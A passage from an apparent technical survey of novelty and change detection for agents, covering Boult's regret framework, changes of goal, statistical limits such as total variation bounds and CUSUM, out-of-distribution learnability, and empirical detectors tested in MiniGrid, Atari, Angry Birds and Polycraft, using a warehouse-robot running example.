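The most important combination for changes of goal is an imperceptible novelty with high world regret and low observation regret. Suppose the blue crates contain frozen food, and the cooling packs in today's batch have failed. The robot should take these crates straight to the cold store, but they look like any other blue crates, so it takes them to the dock, where the food thaws. Its world regret is high because going to the cold store would have saved the food, but its observation regret is zero because no agent with the same images had any reason to go there.

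A more sensitive detector would not help. The faulty crates and the sound ones give $P(\check{w}) = P(w)$, so the recognition function receives the same input in both cases. Any fixed rule that raises an alarm over today's crates would raise the same alarm on an ordinary day. (If a change alters how often certain observations occur, without producing any single new one, detection becomes a statistical problem, with its own limits.)

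Boult and colleagues define a managed novelty by low agent regret. Read literally, that definition includes the thawing food, since the delivery went perfectly by the robot's own measure. Their full table of subtypes is stricter and requires both world regret and observation regret to be low, which makes the food a nuisance. The stricter reading is clearly better here.

Boult and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid nuisance novelties, or at least to allow for them in their metrics. This is sensible for a benchmark, which should not penalise an agent for missing something it could not see. But following this advice also tends to exclude from tests the situation in which an agent fails by the true standard with no sign that anything is wrong.

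### Extending the framework to goals

The framework does not cover changes of goal. The task $\mathcal{T}$ appears as a subscript on every dissimilarity and regret function and stays the same. Balloch and colleagues say that their classification of novelties can be considered a specification of Boult's world novelties. They explicitly state that the agent's mission is the same before and after the change, and they leave changes to goals and rewards for future work. Their "GoalLocationChange" novelty only moves the square that the agent has to reach. Everything below about changed goals therefore extends the framework.

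Because the task determines dissimilarity, a change of task changes what counts as novel. In the work on handwriting by Prijatelj and colleagues, a page of familiar words in an unknown hand is novel if the task is to identify the writer, but not if it is to transcribe the text. An agent that misses a change of task will keep measuring novelty by the old standard, so it will flag things that no longer matter and overlook things that now do.

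Boult and colleagues also treat each choice of functions and thresholds as a separate theory of novelty. Replacing $\mathcal{T}$ with another task therefore switches theories, and no event inside either theory corresponds to the replacement. To represent a change of goal as an event, we have to make the standard of success part of the world state.

Cart-Pole already works this way, apparently by accident. Boult and colleagues list the limits on the cart's position and the pole's angle among the components of $w$, and the agent observes neither. Suppose the position limits narrow from ±2.4 to ±1. The cart and pole move exactly as before, so every prediction remains correct and $D_o$ is zero. World dissimilarity uses the same formula without $P$, so it picks up a difference of 1.4 in each limit and comes to $1.4^2 + 1.4^2 = 3.92$. The test agent gives no weight to the cart's position. If its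 cart drifts out to 1.5, it now fails at every step, although an agent that knew the new limits could have stayed nearer the centre. (This assumes that the round continues after a failure, since a sudden stop would itself be evidence.)

We can write the warehouse's state in the same way, as $w = (e, g)$, where $e$ is the physical condition of the building and $g$ is what the managers want. When the evening pickup moves to the side gate, $g$ changes to $g'$, and so does the truck's position, which is part of $e$. If the robot's camera never covers the gate and nobody at the dock behaves differently, the robot's observations are the same as before. It delivers 40 blue crates, earns 40 points and leaves the truck empty. World regret counts all 40 crates, while observation regret, measured by the score, is zero.

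The robot can get evidence of $g'$ only through its effects on $e$, such as the crates piling up at the dock. An agent therefore usually can't notice a change in the intended goal until people act on that change somewhere the agent can observe. The delay depends on the people and the layout of the building, and very little on the robot's detector.

A change in the stated goal is easier to classify, because the task file is part of the world and $P$ covers it whenever the robot opens it. The technician's edit to "red" is imperceptible during the shift and becomes an observation novelty when the robot next reads the file.

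The framework fits changes to the pursued goal worst. When an engineer retrains the controller overnight, the change is in $f_t$, the function that recognises states and chooses actions. The 2020 version by Boult and colleagues allows for this by giving $f_t$ a time index, since learning can alter it. But all of their novelty types apply to states of the world or observations of them, not to changes in the agent. Retraining could also alter the set $N$ or the conditions for entering it, so the process for registering novelty may have changed too. The robot is left with indirect evidence, such as a run of red crates in the delivery log, if the log is among its observations.

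Only an outside observer who knows the true task can compute world regret in any of these cases, and such observers are rarer than the formulas imply. Prijatelj and colleagues write that samples only approximate the true task, so world dissimilarity and world regret are "never truly known". They used human labels for the video clips as a substitute. Similarly, the managers can say that a particular delivery was wrong, but they have no complete formula for what they want.

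### A test for novelty or a list of novelties

Boult and colleagues call their approach *implicit*. It tests whether something is novel, much as an equation $f(x,y)=0$ determines which points belong to a shape without giving a procedure for drawing it. A *generative* theory, such as Langley's, describes transformations that produce new environments. Boult and colleagues contend that every generative theory must be incomplete, because the worlds it can construct and any enumerable set of transformations between them form a closed world. They accept that a generative model can be consistent with their definitions.

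Molineaux and colleagues took the generative approach, and they present their framework as the first to supply infinitely many novelties that no expert selected by hand. This does not answer the objection, because an infinite set of novelties can still leave out whole kinds. Their language cannot describe what an agent observes, so its endless variants of Cart-Pole include none in which the player can no longer observe the pole.

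The implicit approach is not fully open either. Someone has to choose which variables make up $w$ before the test runs, and a change in anything left out will not count as a world novelty, just as an equation in $x$ and $y$ cannot describe a shape that extends outside the plane. Someone also has to choose the dissimilarity function, and Boult and colleagues warn against deciding too confidently in advance what matters to a task, since novel states may affect it in unpredictable ways.

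Molineaux and colleagues grant that agent-relative definitions can show how well prepared an agent is for a new challenge, but they object that such definitions rule out a fair comparison between agents with different histories. This objection is weaker for video classification, where every system can receive the same clips in the same order. Even there, Prijatelj and colleagues ask that systems start without prior knowledge or declare what they have, because otherwise the benchmark partly measures what they learned beforehand. The problem is harder to avoid for agents that act. Two robots may begin a shift with identical records, but if one turns into aisle 3 and the other into aisle 4, their histories differ, and the same spill may be new to only one of them.

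Benchmark designers have had practical reasons to prefer a list of categories. Gamage and colleagues describe Boult's framework but build their Angry Birds novelties from the SAIL-ON levels, because categories help them cover a wide range of changes and see which kinds defeat an agent. Doctor and colleagues also have the reservation that the theoretical frameworks consider novelty in terms of an agent's performance and do not assess how complex the domain is.

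A full description of a changed goal needs both approaches. The T-transformation that replaces a performance calculation specifies exactly how the standard has changed, and the perceptual operator specifies what the agent can observe of that change.

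## How much evidence a detector needs, and when none suffices

A change can leave evidence even when no single observation is new. Suppose the scanner at the dock used to misread 5% of the crates and now misreads 10%. The robot has seen misreads before, so no single misread reveals the change. The robot can detect it only from how often misreads occur, and it needs many crates to tell a 5% rate from a 10% rate.

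### When two worlds produce the same histories

Chance affects much of what the robot records, including which crates arrive, when the camera image blurs and, if the policy involves randomness, which moves the robot makes. A world and a policy $\pi$ together fix a probability distribution over observation histories. Let $P_0^\pi$ be this distribution if nothing has changed, and $P_1^\pi$ the distribution if a particular change has occurred. The robot can detect the change only if

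$$P_0^\pi \neq P_1^\pi.$$

If the agent's observations have the same probability distribution with and without a change, any alarm rule will go off equally often in both cases, however much data or computing power it uses. For example, the agent can't detect that a storeroom behind a locked door has been rearranged, because the rearrangement doesn't affect anything it observes.

The criterion also applies to goals. A change in the managers' wishes leaves the two distributions equal until its effects reach the robot. When an engineer retrains the controller, the policy changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, so the comparison is between $P^{\pi}$ and $P^{\pi'}$. If both policies lead to the same deliveries, a detector that reads only the delivery log cannot distinguish them.

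### The floor under the two error rates

If the distributions differ, the next question is by how much. *Total variation distance* is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

$$d_{TV}(P_0,P_1) = \sup_A |P_0(A) - P_1(A)|.$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no histories in common. An alarm rule amounts to a set $A$ of histories that trigger the alarm. Its false-alarm rate is $P_0(A)$, the chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, and its miss rate is $1-P_1(A)$, the chance of silence when something has. Adding them gives

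$$P_0(A) + \big(1 - P_1(A)\big) = 1 - \big(P_1(A) - P_0(A)\big) \geq 1 - d_{TV}(P_0,P_1).$$

Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026), in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, state this bound for rules that may also raise the alarm at random. A robot that never raises the alarm has a false-alarm rate of 0 and a miss rate of 1, while one that decides by tossing a coin has a rate of one half for each. In both cases the two rates add up to 1, and no rule can achieve a lower sum when the distance is zero. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) concludes more generally that any test must sometimes make one of the two errors unless the distributions have essentially nothing in common.

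Suppose a change is visible only in a back corner of the warehouse, and at each step the robot has a 0.001 chance of being there, independently of earlier steps. After 1,000 steps, the chance that it has never been there is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Each history without a visit has the same probability in both worlds, so the distance is at most 0.63 and the two error rates add up to at least about 0.37. This holds even if a single visit would reveal for certain whether the change had happened. The lower bound falls to 5% after about 3,000 steps and to 1% after about 4,600.

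This calculation assumes that the robot is looking for one specific change. Usually it has to watch for many at once, and the bound then becomes stricter. Suppose half of all crates used to be blue, and after a change the share is either 30% or 70%. If the robot sees a single crate, no rule can beat guessing in both cases, because any rule that does better than guessing in one does worse by the same amount in the other. With two crates, the robot has a weak test, which is to check whether their colours match (counting only blue and not blue). The chance of a match rises from 50% to 58% in either case.

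In general, a useful test has to separate all mixtures of the unchanged worlds from all mixtures of the changed ones. The statistician Lucien Le Cam proved this under a technical restriction that many realistic problems violate. Larsson and colleagues remove the restriction, and one of their examples shows why it mattered. Suppose a sensor normally gives readings spread evenly between 0 and 1, but may have frozen at an unknown value. A single reading is no help, since any value could come from either condition. Yet the total variation distance between the even spread and every finite mixture of frozen values is 1, which would suggest that a perfect test exists. Larsson and colleagues get the right answer by also including certain limits of those mixtures. Two readings are enough to detect the fault, because a frozen sensor gives exactly the same value twice.

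More time usually helps a detector, but not always. *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (2015) studies systems whose hidden state changes by chance and produces a visible output at each step. A warehouse robot with a fixed policy and finite memory fits this description. A monitor that reads a single sequence of outputs can tell two such systems apart with arbitrarily small error if and only if their total variation distance is 1. If the robot gets only one chance to see a clue and may miss it, the distance stays below 1 and waiting longer does not help.

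An efficient algorithm can decide whether the distance is exactly 1. But Kiefer (2018) proves in *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* that approximating it in general is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a difficult logical puzzle. Even with perfect models of both worlds, a designer might therefore be unable to work out how much detector error is unavoidable.

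### How long detection takes

A working robot has to decide after every crate whether to raise the alarm or wait for more evidence. Statisticians call this problem *quickest change detection*. The aim is to raise the alarm soon after a change without causing too many false alarms.

The standard method is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure, which E. S. Page introduced as a heuristic. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain it in terms of two known distributions, $f_0$ before the change and $f_1$ after it. Each observation $X_n$ adds to a running total the logarithm of how much more likely it is under $f_1$ than under $f_0$. The total never falls below zero:

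$$W_n = \max\left\{0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)}\right\}, \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

The alarm sounds when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$. For the scanner, a misread adds $\ln(0.10/0.05) \approx 0.693$, and a correct reading subtracts about 0.054. While the misread rate is 5%, the total falls by about 0.017 per crate on average and stays near zero because of the reset. Once the rate is 10%, the total rises by about 0.0207 per crate on average. Without the reset at zero, months of good readings would build up a large negative total, which new misreads would first have to cancel.

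The average gain after the change is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* $D(f_1\|f_0)$, which measures how much evidence one observation supplies on average. If the robot tolerates false alarms at a rate of $\alpha$ per step, a suitable threshold is $|\ln\alpha|$, and the delay is roughly

$$\frac{|\ln \alpha|}{D(f_1\|f_0)}.$$

At a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 crates, the detector needs $\ln(10{,}000)/0.0207$, or about 450 crates. Among those, there would be around 45 misreads, up from 22 before the change.

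By the formula, looking for a smaller change lengthens the delay far more than tightening the limit on false alarms. Making the limit a hundred times stricter, at one false alarm per million crates, lengthens the delay by only half, to about 670 crates. But if the misread rate rises only from 5% to 6%, the delay at the original limit is about 9,300 crates, nearly as long as the average wait for a false alarm.

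Xie and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with a stream of random numbers whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 at step 500, a shift too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects it 60 steps later. Lowering the threshold to 1 would speed up detection, but on this stream it causes a false alarm at step 112.

No other method can do fundamentally better than CUSUM under these assumptions. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a procedure by its average delay in the worst case, when the change comes at the least favourable moment and follows the least favourable observations. Lorden proved that CUSUM's delay approaches the best possible as false alarms become rarer. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, describes this as the first optimality result for the worst-case problem. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard,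 whatever the permitted false-alarm rate. The worst moment for a change under CUSUM is when the total is zero, because the total then has to rise all the way to the threshold.

The figure of 450 is a rough estimate, because the formula becomes accurate only as false alarms become very rare. The threshold is also higher than the limit requires, so the robot could lower it and react sooner. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) tests a more refined formula for a related problem, in which the time of the change follows a known probability distribution. When the probability of a false alarm was about 12%, the formula predicted a delay of 10.3 steps, but simulations gave 6.9. When it was about six in a million, the formula predicted 30.2 steps and simulations gave 27.6.

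A more serious limitation is that the basic theory assumes that both distributions are known and the observations are independent. The robot may know its scanner's usual misread rate, but it can hardly know what the rate will be after an unforeseen fault.

### Where the agent looks

The scanner supplies evidence whatever the robot does, but other evidence depends on where the robot goes, which is why the policy $\pi$ appears in the criterion. Suppose a truck is normally at the side gate on 5% of the robot's visits, and on 10% once the haulage firm has moved its pickup there. A robot that always drives straight to the dock never sees the gate, so $P_0^\pi$ and $P_1^\pi$ are equal under its policy. They differ under a policy that includes detours past the gate.

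Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing*, extend the theory to an observer whose actions affect what it sees. Each action $a$ has its own divergence $I_a$, the evidence that one observation made with that action supplies on average. If false alarms must be at least $\gamma$ steps apart on average, no procedure can have a worst-case delay much below

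$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{\max_a I_a}$$

when $\gamma$ is large. Veeravalli and colleagues assume that for every possible change at least one action has $I_a > 0$. Without that assumption, a change could leave no trace in any observation. The observer could then only sound the alarm blindly, and the worst-case delay would be at least $\gamma$ steps instead of growing with the logarithm of $\gamma$.

The observer does not know which change to expect, so it does not know which action is most informative. For example, a robot may be able to watch only one of three aisles at a time, when a change affects just one of them. While it watches aisle 1, it cannot tell a change in aisle 2 from a change in aisle 3, or either from no change. Veeravalli and colleagues' procedure uses the most recent observations to estimate which change most likely happened, then picks the action that would best reveal it. It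 ignores older observations because those from before the change would bias the estimate. At a few set times it picks an action at random, so that it does not keep choosing actions based on a wrong estimate.

Exploring at random with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ at every step, as an earlier method did, lengthens the delay by a factor of roughly $1/(1-\varepsilon)$, or 25% if a fifth of all steps are random. Veeravalli and colleagues avoid this extra delay, to a first approximation, by making exploration an ever smaller share of all steps. *Learning Where to Look* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) also achieves the shortest possible delay to a first approximation. Its method treats the data streams like slot machines with unknown payouts and gradually concentrates on the most informative ones. One version requires only that the average of at least one stream shifts, so the observer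 doesn't need to know the distributions.

In these models, the only drawback of checking one place is not checking another. The warehouse robot also has crates to deliver, and detours take time from that. If it detours past the side gate on every trip, it should notice the moved pickup after about 450 trips, by the same arithmetic as for the scanner. If it detours on one trip in 20, it needs about 9,000 trips. Either way it makes about 450 detours after the change, but detouring on every trip also means 20 times as many detours while nothing is wrong. How often it should check depends on how likely a change is and how much each misdirected delivery costs.

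Sometimes a probe is risky as well as slow. The game-playing agent that avoided lava could have tested it by stepping on it once, but in the original game that step would have ended the round.

Probing cannot help if $P_0^\pi = P_1^\pi$ for every policy $\pi$ that the agent could follow. This is true of the second cart and pole in the Cart-Pole example, which the player could neither see nor affect. Whether it is also true of the managers' wishes depends on what the robot can do. If it can ask the managers where they want the crates, and they answer truthfully, one question may reveal more than thousands of detours. If it cannot ask, and the new wish does not affect the behaviour of anyone it could observe, it cannot detect the change.

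### Learning from familiar examples alone

So far the detector has had some description of what a change would look like, but an agent facing an unforeseen change has only its experience of the old conditions. Researchers working on *out-of-distribution detection* study whether a system can learn from familiar examples alone to recognise inputs from a different source.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, give the problem a precise form. A learner receives $n$ examples from a familiar distribution and chooses a rule $h$ from a set of candidates. It is then tested on a mixture in which an unknown share $\alpha$ of the inputs is unfamiliar. The rule's risk is its expected error on this mixture,

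$$R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)R^{in}(h) + \alpha R^{out}(h),$$

where $R^{in}$ is the error on familiar inputs and $R^{out}$ the error on unfamiliar ones. Detection is *learnable* for a collection of familiar and unfamiliar distributions if one learning method gets as close as desired to the best available rule as $n$ grows, at a rate that holds across the whole collection.

Fang and colleagues derive a necessary condition:

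$$\inf_h R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{in}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{out}(h).$$

The condition requires the candidates to include rules that come arbitrarily close to the best result on familiar inputs and the best result on unfamiliar inputs at the same time. It fails when the two kinds of input overlap. For example, familiar crates might weigh between 10 and 20 kg and unfamiliar ones between 18 and 28 kg, with weights spread evenly over each range. Accepting everything gives zero error on the familiar crates, and rejecting everything gives zero error on the unfamiliar ones, so the right-hand side is zero. But a fifth of each kind weighs between 18 and 20 kg, so if half the crates are unfamiliar, every rule misclassifies at least 10% of the crates. The best rule accepts crates in the overlap if unfamiliar ones are rare and rejects them if they are common, and the training examples contain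 no information about how common they are.

It follows that detection is not learnable over the collection of all possible distributions, provided the candidates differ at all in what they accept. Fang and colleagues then rule out overlap and find that learning can still be impossible. Their theorem for this case makes three assumptions about the candidate rules:

- For every input, at least one rule rejects it.
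- There is no limit on how many different inputs a rule may accept.
- The *VC dimension* is finite, which means there is a largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination.

Neural networks of a fixed size generally have finite VC dimension. That property normally guarantees learnability in ordinary classification, but it does not guarantee it for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Fang and colleagues prove similar theorems for a measure that depends only on whether familiar inputs rank above unfamiliar ones.

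They also find cases where a learner can succeed. If there are finitely many possible inputs, and familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, it can succeed when the candidates include nearly every possible rule. If there are finitely many familiar distributions over a bounded range of inputs, it can succeed exactly when each familiar distribution has a single rule that is nearly optimal against all the unfamiliar distributions that might accompany it. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

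Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that part of this pessimism comes from the definition. Fang and colleagues require a number of examples, fixed in advance, that suffices for every distribution in the collection, which Garov and Chaudhuri call *uniform* learnability. In *non-uniform* learnability, the learner must still stop eventually and meet the same standard of accuracy, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the distribution. In several cases, this change turns a negative result into a positive one.

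| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance apart | Yes | Only with a further limit, such as a known bound on the spread of familiar inputs |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one kind varies smoothly to a known degree | Yes | Only with a further limit of the same sort |
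| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex (has no dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| As above, and familiar inputs have a probability density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even with bounded spread |

The proof for the first row uses the same arithmetic as the rarely visited corner. Suppose familiar crates weigh between 10 and 20 kg, with all weights equally likely, and the robot stops learning after 1,000 of them. Its rule has to accept most weights in that range, or it would reject too many familiar crates. Suppose it accepts 14.2 kg. In a second warehouse, familiar crates have the same weights, except that the one in 100,000 that would have fallen in a narrow gap around 14.2 kg weighs 30 kg instead. Unfamiliar crates there weigh exactly 14.2 kg. With a probability of 99%, none of the first 1,000 familiar crates weighs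 30 kg, so they look just like those in the first warehouse. The robot then learns the same rule and accepts every unfamiliar crate as familiar.

More training does not help, because for any number of examples, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs can be too narrow to detect reliably. Garov and Chaudhuri show that every learning method has an expected error of at least $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ on some pair of non-overlapping distributions, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of inputs that are unfamiliar. If half are unfamiliar, the bound is 25%. Their argument also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable.

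The difficulty disappears if unfamiliar crates always differ by more than 0.5 kg from any possible familiar weight, because the robot can then safely accept everything within 0.5 kg of a crate it has already seen. A range of 10 kg contains 20 bins of 0.5 kg, and about 2,400 examples give a 95% chance that the robot wrongly rejects at most 5% of familiar crates. It never accepts an unfamiliar one. If the range is unknown, the robot cannot calculate this number beforehand, but it can keep collecting examples until it has enough, so the problem is non-uniformly rather than uniformly learnable.

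These are worst-case results, as if an opponent chose the distributions after studying the learning method. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well on benchmarks because real data is easier to handle than the worst case. The theory also treats each input separately. A robot that compared several crates would notice that 14.2 kg kept recurring, much as two equal readings reveal a frozen sensor. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest studying detection from whole batches of inputs in future work.

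### Three ways to be unable to notice

The statement that an agent "cannot" notice a change may thus mean three different things, and the remedies differ.

In the strongest sense, "no evidence suffices" means that no evidence exists, because the change leaves the distribution of histories the same under every policy the agent could follow. The robot can then detect the change only if someone gives it a new source of information, such as a camera at the gate or a way to ask.

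In other cases *too little evidence has arrived*. A robot that has passed the side gate 30 times since the pickup moved will have seen a truck there about three times, compared with the usual one or two. It can wait or probe more often, and the delay formula shows roughly how long detection will take. That may be too long for a short task, as when the detector needs 450 trips but the robot will be switched off after 200.

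Finally, the evidence may be available even though *no learner is guaranteed to use it*. A robot that knew to look for crates of exactly 14.2 kg would recognise the first one, but a robot that learns only from familiar crates has no guarantee of doing so, however many it sees. A guarantee requires an assumption about how changes differ from normal conditions, and it holds only while that assumption is true. A detector may still succeed without a guarantee if its built-in assumptions happen to suit the change.

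## How agents detect changed surroundings and changed behaviour in others

Many agents' detectors rely on the assumption that a change will make a prediction fail. The agent raises an alarm if what happens differs too much or too often from what it predicted. The predictions may come from a neural network, learned rules, or knowledge the agent's designers wrote down.

### Surprise in a learned world model

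*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) uses predictions from DreamerV2, a neural world model that learns to predict the images an agent will see. At each step the model can form an estimate $z_t$ of the current situation from the history of earlier images and actions, $h_t$, or from that history together with the new image, $x_t$. While the world behaves as it did in training, the new image changes the estimate little. The model's *surprise* is the gap between the two estimates, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$.

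The usual approach is to choose a threshold for surprise by hand. But a good threshold depends on how large the changes will be, and for unforeseen changes nobody knows that. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead calculate a limit from the model itself, by having it estimate the situation with part of its input missing. Write $q$ for the full estimate, $p(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$, and $h_0$ for an empty history. The agent raises an alarm when

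$$D\big(q\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\big) > D\big(q\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_0)\big) - D\big(q\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_0,x_t)\big).$$

The left side is the surprise, and the right side is the limit, which measures how much closer the image alone brings the model to its full estimate, compared with no input at all. Suppose the estimate from no input is 8 units from the full estimate and the estimate from the image alone is 3 units from it, so the limit is 5. If the warehouse robot turns left at the end of aisle 3 and sees the dock door as expected, its surprise might be 1. If someone has bricked up the door, the history is misleading, and the surprise might rise to 7, which triggers the alarm. A very strange image can push the limit below zero, which guarantees an alarm because surprise is never negative. The inequality is only an approximate guide because Kullback–Leibler divergence is not a true distance, so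 the surprise can exceed the limit when nothing has changed.

To test the method, Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in the grid-world puzzles of MiniGrid, in Atari games and in DeepMind Control, a set of simulated robots. They then changed something and let the agents continue without further training. They compared the method with two others, RIQN and PP-MARE. RIQN uses an ensemble of neural networks to predict features of the next observation and feeds the errors into the CUSUM procedure. PP-MARE uses the same world model in a simpler way, comparing predicted images pixel by pixel and checking the difference against a hand-tuned threshold.

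In unchanged environments, the new method's false-alarm rate was at most 1% everywhere. RIQN's averaged 31% in Atari and 28% in DeepMind Control, and reached 52% in MiniGrid. The delays varied much more:

| Change | Delay in steps: new method | PP-MARE | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: the cars become invisible | at most 0.01 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Kangaroo: the player suddenly switches floors | 9.9 | 85.2 | 166.3 |
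| SeaQuest: gravity grows stronger | 45.8 | 24.1 | 157.3 |
| Boxing: one of the player's arms stops working | 52.6 | 22.5 | 347.5 |
| Cart-Pole: the pole becomes heavier | 51.9 | 45.4 | 6.2 |
| Four-legged robot: strong extra damping in the joints | 112.9 | 52.9 | 103.0 |

The new method detected the invisible cars immediately, but it needed dozens of steps to detect some changes that affect only how things move. RIQN's excellent result on the heavier pole is less impressive given that its false-alarm rate in Cart-Pole was as high as 68%. None of the methods really detected the damped joints. The new method distinguished that change from unchanged conditions with an AUC of 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing.

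For many of the changes, these delays also exclude the time before the agent's first chance to observe a difference, such as when it tries the broken door or the disabled arm. A robot that drives past the side gate once a month and recognises the moved pickup immediately would have a delay of zero, even if the pickup had moved weeks earlier.

A world model can also flag a view as novel only because the agent rarely saw it in training. In one MiniGrid experiment, Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal square, so that reaching it no longer completed the task, and counted transitions as novel only if they involved the false goal. The world-model method was 49% accurate, compared with 21% for RIQN. The agent had always crossed the map in one direction during training, so it had rarely seen the door from the far side. The method flagged that view as novel even though it had been possible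 before the change. When the experimenters trained an agent from both sides of the map, accuracy rose to 91%.

### Rules that stop holding

An agent can use learned rules to detect change with a yes-or-no test instead of a graded measure of surprise. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent called WorldCloner, which represents its environment as rules. Each rule gives the conditions that must hold, the action and the effect. One rule might be that if the agent holds the yellow key in front of a locked door and performs "unlock", the door becomes unlocked. The agent learns these rules from symbolic descriptions of its grid environment, which list each object's type, colour and position.

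The agent reports a change if the same rule fails twice in a row, or if predictions in the same state fail on more than two consecutive visits. A single error is therefore not enough. This works well in a small grid world where the same action always has the same effect. In an empty grid, the rules predicted the next state almost perfectly after about 2,000 training steps.

Balloch and colleagues tested three changes: a different key opens the door, harmless lava becomes deadly, and deadly lava becomes harmless. They compared WorldCloner with DreamerV2 and with PPO, a standard learning algorithm without a world model. Neither baseline had a detector, so both kept learning throughout. The researchers measured how quickly each agent recovered but did not report detection or false-alarm rates.

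After the change of key, WorldCloner needed about 980,000 steps to recover, compared with 2.25 million for PPO and 530,000 for DreamerV2. The results from making the lava harmless are more relevant to detection. WorldCloner and PPO both took more than 25,000 steps to react, and DreamerV2 never found the shortcut across the lava in 2.5 million steps. The old route still led to the goal, and an agent that kept to it never tested the lava.

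Exact rules are harder to use in a world with continuous motion, because no two throws of a ball follow quite the same path. *Unsupervised Novelty Characterization in Physical Environments Using Qualitative Spatial Relations* (Li, Hua and colleagues) deals with this in Angry Birds by describing objects only in qualitative terms. For each pair of objects, the system records whether they overlap, whether they are approaching each other, the direction of one from the other, whether they are far apart, near or touching, and whether each still exists. A bird that smashes a block then produces much the same description whether it arrives from high or low.

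An agent fired birds at random in 170 game levels, ten times each, and the system grouped the 6,233 observed transitions into 593 typical ones. This model covered 93% of the transitions in unseen levels, so about 36 of the 520 test transitions did not fit it even though nothing had changed. The detector therefore counts only repeated exceptions, because gaps in the model tend to produce scattered ones, while a bird that has become bouncier produces the same exception repeatedly.

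Li and colleagues introduced five changes to the game, which fall under the first three types of DARPA's 2019 list: new objects, changed attributes and changed representations. A new type of bird and an upside-down screen were clearly detectable after five levels. A bouncier red bird and tougher wooden blocks took about 20 levels to detect reliably, and extra air resistance was still hard to detect at that point. The detector raised no false alarms, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy because the experimenters set the threshold at the highest count they had seen in the unchanged game.

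An agent that updates its model after each alarm can become worse at detecting later changes. In a follow-up test, once the system had added the bouncy bird's behaviour to its model, the bird with extra air resistance no longer stood out, because the two changes produce similar movements.

### Comparing a plan with its outcome

An agent that plans can also get expectations from its plan, because each step should make the next one possible. *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea in a cognitive architecture, a design that connects separate components for perception, memory and reasoning. The agent predicts the state that should follow each action and looks for novelty when the observed state differs from the prediction.

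Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues extended the approach in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds* and tested it in Polycraft, a modified version of Minecraft. The agent has to craft a pogo stick by cutting trees, mining, trading and collecting rubber, while a rival competes for the same materials. Its designers gave it enough knowledge to predict the result of every interaction in the normal game. It flags a possible change if it can find no plan for a goal that should be achievable, if a condition for the next step unexpectedly fails, or if an action has an effect it didn't predict. A separate component, the *agent model*, predicts what other actors will do.

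The evaluation covered 288 changes, 72 of which the developers had not seen while building the agent. Each change appeared in three trials of 50 games, starting after a random number of normal games between 5 and 20. Correct detection again required an alarm after the change and none before it. The ten categories correspond to the eight SAIL-ON levels plus attributes and representations.

| Category (SAIL-ON level) | Correct, rules only | Games missed before alarm | Correct, with agent model | Games missed before alarm |
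|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (1) | 95.9% | 0.00 | 88.9% | 0.00 |
| Attributes | 86.7% | 0.51 | 85.4% | 0.65 |
| Representations | 85.0% | 0.18 | 84.3% | 0.65 |
| Other actors (2) | 92.3% | 0.00 | 96.3% | 0.00 |
| Actions (3) | 61.1% | 3.76 | 74.1% | 1.23 |
| Relations (4) | 96.3% | 0.00 | 90.7% | 0.00 |
| Interactions (5) | 64.2% | 0.06 | 68.5% | 0.24 |
| Environments (6) | 92.2% | 0.10 | 95.5% | 0.48 |
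| Goals (7) | 70.0% | 3.21 | 95.6% | 0.13 |
| Events (8) | 77.3% | 1.12 | 77.3% | 2.44 |

The rules alone did well when something new appeared in the room or stood in the wrong place. They did worst on actions, interactions and goals. These categories often depend on what others choose to do, but the rules mostly predict the effects of the agent's own actions. Adding the agent model helped in all three, although it raised the overall share of trials with a false alarm from 3.2% to 6.1%.

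Even rare false alarms can spoil a long trial. In three trials without any change, the agent model raised a false alarm in only 3 of 150 games, but those games spoiled two of the three trials. A version that used only camera images did much worse, raising false alarms in 34% of trials and detecting changes correctly in 57%.

Goel and colleagues also added a component that learns new actions by trial and error. This full version detected the most changes, 88.7%, but completed fewer tasks than the version with rules only. They suspect a feedback loop: the agent's experiments altered the environment, other actors responded, and the agent model flagged their responses as new. An agent that acts on its surroundings can thus cause some of the changes it detects. (They ran each version only once, so small differences between versions may be chance.)

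### Noticing that another agent wants something else

The figures for goals are the most direct evidence on level 7. In one of these tests, the rival starts going for diamond ore early in the game. The rules do not detect this change in when the rival chooses to mine diamond, because the move is legal and has its normal effect.

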